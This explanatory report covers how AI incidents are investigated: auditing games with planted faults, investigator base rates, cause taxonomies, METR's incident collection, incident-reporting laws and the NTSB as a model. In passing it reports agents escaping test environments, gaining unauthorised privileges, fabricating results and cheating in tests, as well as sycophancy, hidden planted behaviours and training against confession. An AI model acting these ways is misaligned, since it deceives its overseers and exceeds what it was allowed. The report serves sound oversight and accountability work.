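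AuditBench also showed that the difficulty of an investigation depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from examples. Additional training against confessing made models even harder to investigate.

Natural faults probably resemble the examples more than the documents. The documents in Marks and colleagues' training data explained the supposed biases, so a team searching the data could find something close to a written statement of the cause. OpenAI, by contrast, connected the goblins to the Nerdy reward only by comparing scores.

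A planted fault also usually has one correct explanation. But if several small changes together made GPT-4o flatter its users, an investigator who named just one of them would be partly right, and a score of correct or incorrect wouldn't reflect that.

Real investigations are easier in one respect, though. The teams in the auditing game didn't know which behaviour to look for, while OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had become sycophantic and roughly when. It also had earlier versions of the model for comparison. Investigators may therefore do better or worse after an incident than the success rates on planted faults suggest.

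An experiment in which every model has a planted fault also can't measure how often investigators would name a cause where none exists. Suppose an investigator finds a training fault in 42% of the cases that have one, reports nothing in the rest, and wrongly names one in 20% of the cases that don't. About 68% of the investigator's positive findings will be right if half of all incidents come from training faults, but only about 19% will be if one in ten does. In an experiment closer to a postmortem, investigators would receive several successive versions of a model, with faults planted in some updates but not others, and try to identify which change, if any, was responsible.

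### What incident records say about causes

Studying many incidents together might reveal patterns that a single investigation misses, but only if the records include causes. Ezell and colleagues propose sorting causes into three types. *System-related* factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as dangerous material in its training data. *Contextual* factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as a prompt injection. *Cognitive* factors are errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request.

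The Hugging Face attack probably involved all three kinds of factor: rewarded cheating (system-related), messages from other agents (contextual) and a mistaken belief about the scorer (cognitive). These factors also affect one another, because training can make a model more likely to reason badly. A record with room for only one cause would therefore lose most of the explanation. The activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep would help investigators mostly with contextual and cognitive factors. To test a system-related factor, they would usually also need the training records.

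METR's collection is the most relevant to agents. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, gaining privileges they shouldn't have had or fabricating results. METR (2026) drew on developers' public reports, private reports from companies to METR, and cases of agents cheating in its own tests. It scored incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and what it did to avoid detection.

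These scores measure what an agent did, so two agents that escape a test environment in the same way would get the same score, even if one did so because training had rewarded escaping and the other because it had misread its instructions. The collection also can't show how common the behaviour is, because it depends on what companies chose to report and which tests METR ran. It is good evidence that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, but it can't show whether the other incidents had the same cause.

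### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require incident reports, but mostly ask for an account of what happened. The table covers the main rules for general AI developers in the European Union, California and New York as of the end of 2026.

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Does it require a causal explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | It requires reports on serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
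| EU Code of Practice for those models | Voluntary, and companies sign up to it | Yes, a root-cause analysis |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or later | It requires an investigation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |

The EU's code has the most demanding reporting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains these rules. Signatories must describe the outputs that led to a serious incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as inputs and failed safeguards. The code doesn't specifically mention reward signals or training data, so a company could perhaps satisfy it without discussing training. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving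 the incident. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, and companies don't have to publish them.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, help protect evidence. Until a company has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, because OpenAI erased the agents' earlier message board when it replaced its package store.

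California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not need to be reported on that ground. New York will require a report within 72 hours, and the text its legislature passed in 2025 also required the date, the reasons and a short description.

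These laws are meant for disasters, and Tay's tweets and ChatGPT's goblins fall well below their thresholds. Yet outsiders learned more from the goblin investigation about how a reward's effects can spread than they are likely to learn from any mandatory report. Postmortems of minor failures will still depend on companies' willingness to write them.

### The crash investigator's powers

Federal law allows NTSB investigators to enter an accident site uninvited, inspect and copy records, and test the wreckage. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents. A manufacturer may help as a formal *party* to the investigation, but the NTSB controls what the parties release while the investigation continues. In April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash, it removed Tesla from the investigation of another fatal crash because Tesla had published information before the NTSB had checked it.

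The NTSB also has to handle trade secrets, and it can disclose one to protect health and safety after notifying the company and giving it a chance to object. The NTSB makes the final decision, whereas in METR's investigation OpenAI did.

In return, the NTSB's findings have limited legal consequences. The agency can recommend changes but not order them, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for companies to be candid. An AI developer that publishes a detailed postmortem has no equivalent protection, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording such as "may have played a part".

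The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can use these powers to check compliance and investigate systemic risks. Those could include an incident like the one at Hugging Face if the model were on the European market, but the model behind most of that attack was an internal one that OpenAI never released.

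Stronger investigative powers would not have answered every question in Tempe either, because replaying the car's data could not explain the classifier's labels. With a language model, experts who had access to the finished system could rerun an incident with one fact changed. To run an ablation, they would also need the developer's training code and data, and enough computing power to retrain the model.
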